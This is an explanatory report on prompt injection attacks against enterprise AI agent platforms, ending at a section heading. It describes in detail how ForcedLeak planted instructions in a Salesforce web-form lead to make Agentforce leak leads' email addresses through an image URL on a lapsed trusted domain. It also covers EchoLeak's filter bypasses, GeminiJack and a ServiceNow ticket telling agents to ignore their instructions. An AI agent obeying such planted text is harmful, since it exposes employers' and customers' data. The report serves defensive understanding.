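# Prompt injection findings against enterprise agent-building platforms

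## How companies build AI agents, and what prompt injection does to them

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that reaches the model and makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. When the model can only chat, the attack usually causes nothing worse than a bad answer. Companies now connect the same models to customer databases, help-desk tickets and email, so an injected instruction can make the model leak or change business data.

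Many of these companies rent an agent platform instead of writing the connecting software themselves. An agent platform is a vendor's service in which a customer assembles AI agents from instructions, data sources and tools. An agent is a language model with software that lets it choose and carry out steps towards a goal. A tool, which some vendors call an action, is an operation the agent can call, such as querying records or sending an email. Each customer works in its own tenant, a separate installation of the cloud platform with its own data and settings.

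### What the three platforms do

Since 2025, security firms have published attacks on agents from three such platforms. One is Agentforce, made by Salesforce. Salesforce's core product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers, sales prospects and deals. Its *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* presents Agentforce as automation for customer service, sales, marketing and commerce. A retailer might put one Agentforce agent on its website to change delivery addresses and give its sales staff another that answers questions about prospects.

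ServiceNow sells software for service desks, where staff log faults and requests as tickets. Its Now Assist agents work across IT support, human resources and customer service, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist and Agentic AI glossary*. They often work in groups. In a password reset example from ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents*, one agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A central component called the Orchestrator coordinates the agents, and a feature called agent discovery lets agents on the same team find and call each other.

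Microsoft's Copilot Studio is the most general of the three. The *Copilot Studio overview* describes a graphical tool for building agents that answer questions about store hours or employee benefits, pull live data from other systems, and appear on websites, in mobile apps or in the workplace chat program Teams. Its selling point is that builders need no programming skill, so the person who decides what an agent may read and do may know little about security.

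### One harmless request

Microsoft's *Mission 02*, a lesson for new Copilot Studio users, describes an employee who asks an agent how much paid leave she has left. Answering her takes seconds but involves several pieces of software.

When the employee types her question into Teams, the orchestrator, the software that manages the model, builds a prompt around it. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide*, which covers the older of two Agentforce builders, describes the steps. The software first compares the user's message with the name and description of each "subagent", a bundle of related duties that Salesforce used to call a "topic", to find a match. It then combines the message with that subagent's scope, instructions and available tools and, typically, the last six turns of the conversation.

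The model uses this to work out what to do. According to Microsoft's guidance on generative orchestration, the model in Copilot Studio writes a plan, an ordered list of steps that other software executes. It picks tools largely by how well their names and descriptions fit the request. For the leave question, the first step is to look up the employee's entry in a human resources list. The entry shows a balance of 12 days, and its text is added to the model's context, the text on which the model bases its next output.

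Next, the model makes a tool call. It selects the tool that sends Teams messages and fills in its inputs, here the recipient and the wording. Ordinary code then sends the message, using somebody's access rights. According to ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, tools in the Now Assist panel run as the logged-in user. By contrast, according to an older version of Microsoft's questions and answers on generative orchestration, actions started by an automatic trigger had to use the credentials of the agent's maker. These access rights limit what an attacker who can influence the call can do through the tool.

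Before showing the answer, Agentforce's older builder checks that the draft is based on the retrieved information and follows the subagent's instructions, and tries again if the draft fails either check. The chat window then turns the model's raw output into formatted text, clickable links and images.

Agents can also start without a person prompting them. Copilot Studio agents can launch on a schedule or when a database record changes, and Agentforce agents can launch when an event or data change triggers them. An agent launched this way may read text written by a stranger before any employee sees it.

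### What the vendor controls and what the customer controls

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The vendor, though Copilot Studio offers customers some choice | How readily planted text changes the agent's behaviour |
| Orchestration | Mainly the vendor | What enters the prompt and how a plan becomes action |
| Rendering | Mainly the vendor | Whether an answer can contain working links and images |
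| Default configuration | The vendor chooses it; the customer can change many settings | How the agent behaves if nobody intervenes |
| Data sources | The customer | Whose text the agent reads |
| Tools | The customer, from those that the vendor, partners or its own staff supply | What the agent can do |
| Permissions | The customer, within the platform's rules on identity | Which records a tool can reach |
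| Publication channel | The customer | Who can talk to the agent |

Microsoft and Salesforce both use the cloud-computing term "shared responsibility" for the division of duties between vendor and customer. Microsoft's general framework for AI services has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application around it, and the way people use it. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* puts configuration, data sources, connectors and plugins in the application layer. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* assigns encryption, access controls, threat detection and built-in limits on conversation to the vendor, and leaves data governance, agent design and authentication to the customer's administrators. The *Copilot Studio overview* goes further and makes the customer "solely responsible for the design, development, and implementation"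 of its agent, though this appears in a notice mainly about medical and emergency use.

This division is hard to apply to default settings. Microsoft assigns the security duties for a task to whoever performs it, and adds that a provider may offer a security control to the customer as a configuration option. If a protection ships switched off, leaving it off is then both the vendor's choice and the customer's, because the vendor set the default and the customer could have changed it.

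The platforms' menus also place controls of very different strength side by side. A written instruction telling an agent never to discuss payments is just more text in the prompt, and the *Legacy Guide* warns that such instructions do not replace coded business rules. A conditional filter in Agentforce works outside the model and can withhold the payment tools until a customer has proved her identity. Microsoft's guidance on generative orchestration likewise recommends fixed, rule-based flows for payments and deletions, and human approval for medium-risk actions.

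### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile text to the agent, for instance into a chat window on a company's website. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content that the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page or a field in a business record. The attacker may have no access to the agent. An employee then sets off the attack while doing ordinary work, with an employee's access to data.

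In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruitment system in which a model scores CVs against a job description. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model follows that instruction instead of assessing the CV.

People often confuse prompt injection with the related practice of jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its own safety rules. The main harm from jailbreaking is often to the vendor's reputation. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else.

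### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The company's instructions, the employee's question and the record in the leave example all reached the model as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that language models process. The software labels each part by its source, such as the user or a tool. But the labels are in the same sequence, and they influence the model's output along with the rest of the text. The model has no separate input for text whose instructions it must never follow.

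Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compared the two because in both, instructions and data share a channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because its only operation is to predict the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that sort, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

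Experiments give some idea of what goes wrong inside the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, whether it treats a piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or its own reasoning. They trained the classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as user text. Style outweighed the label in passages that resembled the model's own reasoning, which the classifiers identified as reasoning with an average probability of 85% and as user text with only 2%.

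Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate test, plainly worded planted commands succeeded in 0–2% of attempts for every model but one, while text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded in 56–70%. Ye and colleagues used a simple agent that summarised web pages, with models no newer than OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so these rates do not carry over to Agentforce or Copilot Studio. But on those platforms too, a model that resists obvious attacks may still fall to a better-written one.

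Researchers are still studying how far prompt injection can be prevented. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures, but the claim covers only those without an enforced separation between control and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several ways to enforce that separation, including a policy engine outside the model that decides which content may authorise an action. Separation would still leave a gap, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because false data can do harm without posing as an instruction. For example, an agent could pay an invoice with a forged account number while following only its employer's instructions.

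### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the set of three conditions that together make data theft by prompt injection possible: the agent can reach private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send information out. An agent that reads strangers' emails can't leak private data if it has no access to any, or if it has no way to send that data to the attacker.

Agent platforms tend to combine the three because each is useful. A sales agent needs to use the customer database and read enquiries from strangers, and it is more helpful if it can send email. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Zenity Labs, a security firm that has attacked Agentforce, similarly found that the same conditions exist in any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has tools with access to sensitive data.

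Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the trifecta's three parts, and that the agent's route to the outside world is usually the easiest to remove. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. His argument is persuasive for theft, but the trifecta does not cover sabotage. An agent with no route to the outside world can still change a record or grant someone access if it has a tool for doing so.

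### How an image can carry data out

An agent can obviously leak data by email, so a careful company might not let it send any. It can also leak data by displaying images, which seems harmless by comparison. A web page or chat window usually contains the addresses of its pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and the browser requests each picture from the server at its address. The address can include extra text after the file name, which websites use for things like the picture's size. The server receives this text with the request and can log it.

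An attacker who controls a server can exploit this by planting text that makes the agent look up some records and include an image in its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains the records' contents. When the answer appears, the browser requests the image and so sends the data to the attacker. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the image doesn't have to exist.

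A Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule that a website sends to the browser along with a page, can block the request. It lists the domains from which the page may load content, and if the attacker's domain is not listed, the browser never contacts it. The protection fails if an attacker can gain control of a listed domain. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed, as Willison (2025) noted, and the researchers registered it. A rule about images also does not stop an email tool, or a link that a user clicks.

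### CVE numbers, severity scores and the kinds of evidence

When a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor accepts it, the flaw may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which is a public identifier. It often also gets a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, what access the attacker would need and how much damage could follow. It does not measure how many customers have the risky configuration or how many have been harmed. A product with no CVE numbers may still have had flaws, since a cloud vendor can fix them on its own servers without asking customers to install anything.

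Most of what the public knows about attacks on these platforms comes from demonstrations by security firms. A firm finds a way to attack a product, builds a proof of concept (a working example, usually in a test tenant) and publishes it, often after the vendor has made a fix. This shows that the attack worked on a particular version and set-up, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

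Configuration demonstrations support a narrower claim, though they look similar in a headline. The researchers build an agent themselves, give it broad access to tools or weak instructions, and show what an attacker could make it do. The results illustrate the harm those choices can allow. They don't establish whether real companies make the same choices, which depends partly on the vendor's default settings.

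In controlled tests, researchers repeat attacks under fixed conditions and count the successes, as Ye and colleagues did. These tests are the best source of rates and comparisons, but their results are specific to the models and tasks tested. Only field observation, meaning evidence from live systems or actual incidents, can show criminals using these methods, but it misses whatever nobody detected. Vendors' records, such as advisories, release notes and product documentation, are the best guide to what changed and when. They are less reliable on fault, because the vendor has a stake in whether a weakness counts as a defect in its product or a mistake by its customer.

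## Business records that outsiders can write to

Many business records, such as sales enquiries, complaints and fault reports, contain text written by people outside the team that handles them. An attacker-writable record has a field that an outsider or a low-privileged user can fill in. It becomes an entry point for indirect prompt injection when an agent reads that field during routine work and acts with the rights of the employee who asked for its help.

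### How a stranger's text reaches an agent

In Salesforce, a lead is a record of a possible customer, and the Web-to-Lead feature turns a public web form submission into a lead. An administrator chooses the form's fields, generates its HTML code and sends the code to the company's webmaster, according to Salesforce's *Tips for Lead Administrators*. Submissions then become records without manual data entry, as Domingo explains in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating Web-to-Lead Forms in Salesforce*. Assignment rules can pass each lead to a salesperson by region or product, and a default owner receives any lead that no rule covers. A stranger's text can therefore end up in a salesperson's list of leads before anyone has checked it.

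Salesforce lists a user chosen by the administrator, the "default lead creator", as the creator of every lead from the form, even though someone else wrote it. A security rule that trusted records according to their creator would treat a stranger's message as a colleague's. Imports raise a similar problem, because an employee can load up to 50,000 leads from a file, and the people listed in the file may have written some of the text.

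The attacker also needs the agent to read the text, which happens when employees make ordinary requests. In the security firm Noma's test of ForcedLeak, its attack on Agentforce, the employee asked the agent to check a named lead and answer that person's questions. The wording of the request appears in Noma's post, which Nytro (2025) copied to a security forum as *ForcedLeak*. At the Black Hat conference in 2025, Zenity showed an attack on Salesforce Einstein that began when a salesperson asked for the latest cases, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

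Noma's attack depends more on chance, because the attacker has to wait until someone uses the agent to deal with one particular lead. A request for the latest cases brings in whatever arrived recently, so the attacker only has to send something at about the right time. If the company has set an agent to start whenever a new record appears, the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee.

### Whose rights the agent uses

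Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which looks for risky settings in business cloud software, planted instructions in a ServiceNow support ticket. The instructions told any AI agent reading the ticket to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* explains that agents in such a case operate with the permissions of whoever triggered them, often an administrator. An attacker can therefore get data from tickets they don't have permission to read.

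Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C argues that this fix is unavailable for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable".

He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that had just read a lead from a public form would have only the rights of an anonymous website visitor, so it could not look up other customers' email addresses, whatever instructions the lead contained.

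The agent also could not check whether the enquirer had bought anything before, and that check is one reason a salesperson would want an agent. A company could partly solve this problem by having ordinary software fetch the enquirer's history and then withdraw the agent's tools before the agent reads the message. A planted instruction could then expose only what the software had already fetched. But the software would have to track who wrote each piece of text, and the default lead creator in Salesforce shows how easily a system can lose that information.

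### Four ways to plant the text

Lead forms and email addresses that feed a support system are the most open of the common routes. Support tickets usually require a login, but often any employee's login is enough. The ShareLeak attack on a Copilot Studio agent entered through a form attached to a shared list. The list's owner controls who can submit such a form.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Room for text | What can start the reading |
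|---|---|---|---|
| Public lead form | A web browser, no account | At least 32,000 characters in the description field | An employee's question about the lead, or the arrival of a new lead |
| Email turned into a case | An email account anywhere | At least 32,000 characters in the body | An employee's question about the case, or an agent that handles new cases |
| Support ticket | Usually a basic account | Enough for a short instruction, which sufficed in AppOmni's test | An agent that sorts, summarises or updates tickets |
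| Shared-list form | Permission to submit an entry | Depends on the columns the owner created | An employee's question, or the arrival of a new entry |

Sources disagree about how much text a lead can hold. Salesforce's *Lead*, an older developer reference page, gives limits of 32,000 characters for the description and 255 for the company name, while Noma's post gives 42,000 and 40. The difference matters little in practice, because the text Noma planted in the description field was about 400 characters long.

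Email offers at least as much space. The Email-to-Case feature turns incoming messages into cases, Salesforce's term for customers' problems and requests. Salesforce's *EmailMessage*, another older reference page, lists limits of 32,000 characters for the body and 3,000 for the subject line. *The 7 Salesforce Email-to-Case Limitations and Their Operational Impact*, by the consultancy Grazitti, puts the body limit at 131,072. Email also has higher volume limits. Web-to-Lead accepts 500 leads a day unless the customer asks Salesforce for more, while one version of Email-to-Case accepts 1,000 messages per user licence, up to a million, according to Apex Hours' *The Limits You Do not Know in Salesforce*.

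An email can also hide its instructions from an employee who reads it before passing it to an agent. Salesforce stores an HTML version of each message as well as plain text, and HTML formatting can make words invisible to a person but still readable to a model. The Decoder reported that Zenity did this in a Google Doc by writing a prompt for ChatGPT in white letters at font size 1.

On all of these routes, planted text remains a risk for as long as the company keeps the record. Noma points out that it can lie dormant until an employee's routine request triggers it. A salesperson may handle a lead within the hour, or ask an agent for the history of an old enquiry a year later. Companies that secure a form still have to deal with earlier submissions, and Noma advised Salesforce customers to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions.

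### The resemblance to older stored attacks

Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) relays a description of ForcedLeak as the AI-era equivalent of cross-site scripting. In stored cross-site scripting, someone submits code to a website, for instance in a comment, and the site saves it. When another user opens the page, their browser runs the code with that user's access to the site. A planted lead works in much the same way, because one person writes the text and it later takes effect with someone else's rights.

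Second-order SQL injection is even more similar. A customer registers under a name that contains a fragment of database code, and the registration page stores the name safely. Months later, a reporting program pastes the name into a new database command, and the fragment runs. A programmer who inspected only the registration page would find nothing wrong. Web-to-Lead likewise stores submissions correctly, and the problem arises when an agent reads them.

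Programmers have reliable ways to stop both of the older attacks. Before a website displays a comment, it can escape the text by replacing the character that opens an HTML tag with a code that the browser shows as an ordinary symbol. Readers still see what the commenter typed, but the browser doesn't run it. Parameterised queries similarly prevent a database from running user input as commands.

Escaping works because HTML has a fixed grammar in which certain characters mark the start of code, and those characters can be replaced. English has no character that turns a statement into a command, so it can't be escaped in the same way. David C notes that developers can make injection harder by marking external text as data, for example by putting it inside XML tags. Unlike escaping, this does not reliably prevent injection.

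Marking outsiders' text can't fully solve the problem, because a business agent often has to act on what strangers ask. In Noma's test, the employee told the agent to answer the lead's questions, and one of the planted questions was a request for other leads' email addresses. Even if the agent had known exactly which words came from the employee and which from the lead, it would still have needed a rule about which of the lead's questions it may answer. Such a rule has to come from access rights, since escaping the lead's text can't provide it.

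The comparison with cross-site scripting is more useful for the agent's output, because images and links in an answer must be written in a formal notation that software can reliably find and remove. Zenity calls restrictions of this kind "hard boundaries", in contrast to the "soft boundaries" of model training, statistical filters and written instructions. It also complains that because hard boundaries limit what a product can do, vendors often relax them under competitive pressure.

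### What validating and sanitising can achieve

*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) relays Noma's advice to Salesforce customers, which included strictly validating every field that users control, detecting prompt injection, and sanitising data from untrusted sources. This is standard advice for web applications, and it works well for fields with a predictable format. A form can reject a phone number that contains sentences, or use a menu instead of a text box for the customer's industry. The free-text description is the hardest field to validate, because companies include it for customer needs they can't predict.

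A length limit is the simplest defence to try, but it would have to be very tight, since Noma's 400 characters are little more than 1% of the smaller figure for the description field. Noma dismissed the name, company and email fields as too short for its purposes, but a simpler attack needs less room. The hidden sentence in David C's example of a manipulated CV has 62 characters and would fit in Salesforce's 80-character field for last names. An attacker could also try spreading instructions across several fields or records. But a customer with a complicated fault may need several hundred words to describe it, and Grazitti already treats the existing limits on email as an operational problem.

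Filters that search for known phrases catch careless attackers. Costello's ticket included an explicit order for AI agents to ignore their instructions, which a filter could easily detect. Noma's text was written as numbered questions from a customer, so the same filter would miss it. It did include HTML code for an image, which a filter could strip out, but an attacker could ask for the image in plain English. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases for this reason. Such a list would also hold back a customer's complaint that the company's chatbot ignored her instructions.

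A classifier, a model trained to recognise injection attempts, can catch wordings that nobody put on a list, but it will also flag some genuine enquiries and miss some attacks. At 500 leads a day, a false alarm rate of 1% would hold back five genuine enquiries daily. An attacker could easily fill in the form 20 times with different wording. If the classifier missed 5% of attacks and each attempt were independent, the attacker would have a 64% chance of getting at least one version past it. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the agent might still ignore a version that got through.

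David C expects attackers to need several tries, and he advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attack that someone is still refining. A classifier that misses some attempts is still useful, since a single detection can prompt staff to look for the others.

A prompt injection classifier attached to the web form checks only new submissions, so it misses imported leads, emails and records that were already in the database. Running the classifier each time an agent retrieves a record covers all of these, but it requires a check on every retrieval instead of one per submission.

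### GeminiJack: a shared document as the entry point

Checks on form fields don't stop an attacker's text that arrives in an ordinary document. In December 2025 Noma published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant software for companies. The product answers employees' questions using retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the company's email, calendars and documents for relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt.

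Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes an attack that begins when an attacker shares a Google Doc with someone at a company, or sends an email or calendar invitation, with instructions hidden inside. When an employee later runs a routine search, such as for fourth-quarter budget plans, Gemini Enterprise retrieves the attacker's document because it appears relevant. The model then follows the hidden instructions, searching the company's data for sensitive terms and putting the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server.

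News reports called this a "zero-click" attack because nobody has to open the document or follow a link, but an employee still has to run a search that retrieves it. The attacker can make that likely by writing about a subject employees are bound to look up, which gives more control over the timing than submitting a sales lead and waiting for someone to process it.

The attack could reach any data source that the customer's administrators had chosen to let Gemini Enterprise search, because the system had standing access to those sources for every query. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, repeated the claim that one injection could expose years of email and entire document collections. That seems exaggerated for a single answer, because the model would have to write all the stolen text into an image address, but even a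 short extract could contain a password or a salary.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had dealt with the flaw (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). SecurityWeek reported that Noma alerted Google in May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine reported June, probably because Noma wrote the date as 05/06/25. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated the product from Vertex AI Search, which is used to build search services and had the same weakness.

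## ForcedLeak: customer data sent to an expired trusted domain

In July 2025 Noma found a way to get email addresses out of a company's Salesforce database by filling in a form on the company's website. The attack, ForcedLeak, required an employee to ask Agentforce about the resulting lead. It also used an expired domain that Noma bought for $5 and that Salesforce's pages still trusted.

### How Noma built the attack

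Noma first tested whether Agentforce would answer a question unrelated to sales. The researchers asked what colour red and yellow make, and the agent answered orange, according to Nytro's copy of Noma's post. Noma concluded that the agent's limits on subject matter were too loose and that an attacker could exploit this.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. An agent restricted to sales questions would refuse the one about colours but would still look up leads, because that is part of its job. Noma went on to steal a list of leads' email addresses, which a stricter limit on subjects would probably not have protected.

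The researchers then chose the form's description field, which by their count held 42,000 characters, as the place to plant their text.

They also wrote the employee's request. In the final version, the employee asked Agentforce to check the lead named Alice Bob, answer that person's questions, and draft an email to them with the results. Noma called this wording "optimized", which suggests that it had tried others. The wording helps the attacker because it tells the agent to act on whatever questions the lead contains. A request for only a summary would give the agent less reason to follow the planted text, but Noma doesn't report how well the attack worked with such a request.

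The planted text was a list of four numbered questions. The first asked how many leads the company had. The second repeated the question about red and yellow, probably to show the researchers whether the agent was working through the list. The third asked for the leads' email addresses, with any spaces replaced by "%20", the code for a space in a web address. The fourth asked the agent to end its answer with a preview image and supplied a line of HTML for it, with a gap in the image's address for the answer to the third question.

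Agentforce looked up the leads, listed their email addresses and copied the list into the image's URL. When the answer appeared on the employee's screen, the browser requested the image from Noma's domain, sending the list as part of the URL. Noma had set up a server, rented from Amazon, to log every request, extract the stolen data and alert the researchers.

An attentive employee might have noticed something odd, because the third question asked for the addresses outright and the agent's answer would presumably have displayed them. By then, however, the browser would already have sent the data.

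### The lapsed domain

Salesforce's pages had a Content Security Policy (CSP), which should have blocked the request. The version in Noma's post has 22 domain entries for images, most of them used by Salesforce or its subsidiary Slack. One was my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain, and browsers then allowed Salesforce's pages to load images from Noma's server.

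The entry for this domain began with an asterisk, a wildcard that covers every subdomain. Noma's image address started with "cdn", a common label for servers that deliver images and other files, so someone who inspected the address might have mistaken it for ordinary Salesforce traffic.

Customers could not easily have found the problem themselves. Administrators can add domains to the CSP, but according to *Manage Trusted URLs*, an older Salesforce documentation page, Salesforce also includes and updates its own addresses, which do not appear among the customer's entries. A customer could therefore have reviewed every domain on its own list without finding the expired one.

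Noma describes the lapsed domain as essential and claims that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around the CSP. The attack did need a way around the CSP, but the lapsed domain may not have been the only one. The CSP also allowed images from any subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon's cloud customers can store files, and of cloudinary.com, an image-hosting service. An attacker could perhaps have rented storage from Amazon and read the stolen data in its access logs. Noma does not report trying this, but if it would have worked, recovering the lapsed domain would not have been enough to prevent the theft.

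### An allowlist checks names, not owners

A company rents its domain names from a registrar and loses them if it stops paying. After a waiting period, anyone can register a lapsed name. A browser that enforces a CSP compares an image's address with the names on the list, but doesn't check whether a domain has changed owners since it was added. HTTPS doesn't help either, because a new owner can get a valid certificate by proving control of the domain.

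Security researchers use the term "residual trust" for the trust a domain keeps after its owner has gone. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines the same problem in other systems that import domain names, and cites earlier warnings about Maven, a system for distributing Java software. Maven requires anyone publishing under certain names to own the matching domain, so someone who re-registers the domain may be able to publish code under a trusted name.

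Criminals were re-registering expired trusted domains years before Noma did. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign, reported in 2022, in which attackers re-registered the domain of a web analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from that domain, and the attackers used it to steal customers' card details. That attack was worse in one respect, because the shops ran the attackers' code, while ForcedLeak only needed the browser to request an image.

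Renewing a domain costs a few dollars a year, so the cheapest protection is to keep renewing any domain that is still on a list. A company that wants to drop a domain should first remove it from every list it appears on, which requires a record of where those lists are. It can also check registration records regularly for domains that are about to expire or have recently changed hands. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* proposes blocking requests to newly registered domains, including those on CSP allowlists. This rule would catch an attacker who bought a lapsed domain last week, but not one who waited until the domain no longer counted as new.

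Wildcards make this upkeep harder. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) explains that an attacker who controls a single subdomain covered by a wildcard can bypass most of a CSP's protection. Large companies often have forgotten subdomains that still point to cloud services they no longer use, and an outsider may be able to claim the old account. The company would still own the domain, so its registration records would look normal.

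### The comparison with EchoLeak

EchoLeak also got past an allowlist, but without any change in domain ownership. Aim Labs, a security research group, found this attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. He expected more such attacks on popular agents because many platforms share the same weaknesses.

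In EchoLeak, the attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, it retrieves the email and follows the instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that the attack had to get past. The attackers avoided Microsoft's prompt injection classifier by writing as if to the human recipient. A second defence removed web links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common notation for links and images. The third, a content security policy (CSP), blocked images from unknown domains, so the attackers used a Microsoft Teams address. A service at that address fetched any URL it received, which sent the stolen data to the attackers' server.

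Ravia's comparison holds for the overall route. In both attacks, an outsider plants text, an employee's routine request triggers it, and an image carries the data to a domain on the allowlist. The comparison is less accurate about how each allowlist failed, because Microsoft still owned the Teams domain and better tracking of renewals would not have stopped EchoLeak. The method also predates EchoLeak, which Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

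### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing its Trusted URLs list on the output of Agentforce agents. Noma published its findings on 25 September. These dates come from the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

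Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Willison instead describes an audit and correction of the CSP, which he says came before the new restriction on output. Salesforce may have done both. Deleting the domain's entry from the CSP closes the route whoever owns the domain, while regaining the domain closes it only for as long as Salesforce keeps renewing it.

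Salesforce already had a Trusted URLs list, where administrators enter the domains that Salesforce pages may load content from. It then applied the list to what agents write as well. When an answer appears in the Salesforce web app, software replaces any web address not on the list with "URL_REDACTED", according to *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* by PromptArmor, a firm that assesses the risks of AI products. PromptArmor points out that this also removes links to fake login pages.

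| Step in the attack | Effect of regaining the domain | Effect of restricting agent output |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows text in a lead | None | None |
| The agent looks up other leads | None | None |
| The agent writes the attacker's web address in its answer | None | Software removes the address, unless its domain is on the list |
| The browser requests an image from the lapsed domain | The request goes to Salesforce instead of the attacker | The browser makes no request if the address is gone |
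| The employee clicks a link to some other domain | None | Software removes the link, unless its domain is on the list |

Restricting output is the broader of the two fixes, but it does not replace the other. Salesforce's standard addresses are on the list of trusted URLs by default, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI Against Prompt*. If Salesforce let one of those domains lapse, its new owner could again receive data from agents' answers. The software also has to recognise every way of writing a web address. EchoLeak succeeded partly because Microsoft's filter recognised only the usual ones.

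TechNadu describes the new restriction as mandatory, so customers got it without having to do anything. They did have to add the outside domains that their agents legitimately needed, such as those hosting a feedback form or another company's documentation, or those links would stop working. This is safer than an optional protection, because an administrator who ignores the announcement ends up with broken links instead of an exposed database.

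However, TechNadu notes that each trusted domain a customer adds applies to its whole Salesforce installation as well as its agents. According to the older Salesforce documentation, a new entry permits images by default. An administrator who adds a survey site so that an agent can link to it may therefore also allow pages to load images from that site. PromptArmor recommends switching off images for domains that don't need them and avoiding wildcards that cover sites where strangers can publish.

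That second piece of advice is hard to follow when employees rely on such sites. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, which covers a newer product that also removes web addresses by default, uses docs.google.com as its example of a domain to trust. Anyone can create a document there, so a planted instruction could still try to make the agent show an employee a link to the attacker's document, and the software would let the link through.

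### What neither fix changed

After both fixes, an agent could still follow instructions in a lead. Salesforce's alert about Trusted URLs, which The Hacker News quoted, described the list as a defence that works "after a successful prompt injection". The company was limiting the damage from an attack it expected to succeed sometimes, much as David C recommends.

This leaves the attacker other things to try. Planted text might make an agent give a salesperson false information about a customer, which requires no web address. It might also get data out by email, as Noma's own test came close to showing. The employee had asked Agentforce to draft an email to the lead, who was the attacker, with the results of the questions, and one of those results was the list of email addresses. If the employee had sent the draft without reading it properly, the data could have left without an image or a lapsed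 domain. Noma doesn't mention this possibility in its post, and a check on web addresses would not prevent it.

On 14 and 25 August 2025, Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce's standard actions could update a customer's contact details, cancel an order or reset a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. The advisories give prompt injection as the reason but don't mention Noma. These confirmations would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the attack changed no records and only needed the agent to look something up and display an answer.

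Attacks through lead forms were still possible after the two fixes. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records that another firm, Capsule Security, later found a way to take data from Agentforce through public forms.

### How much the demonstration proves

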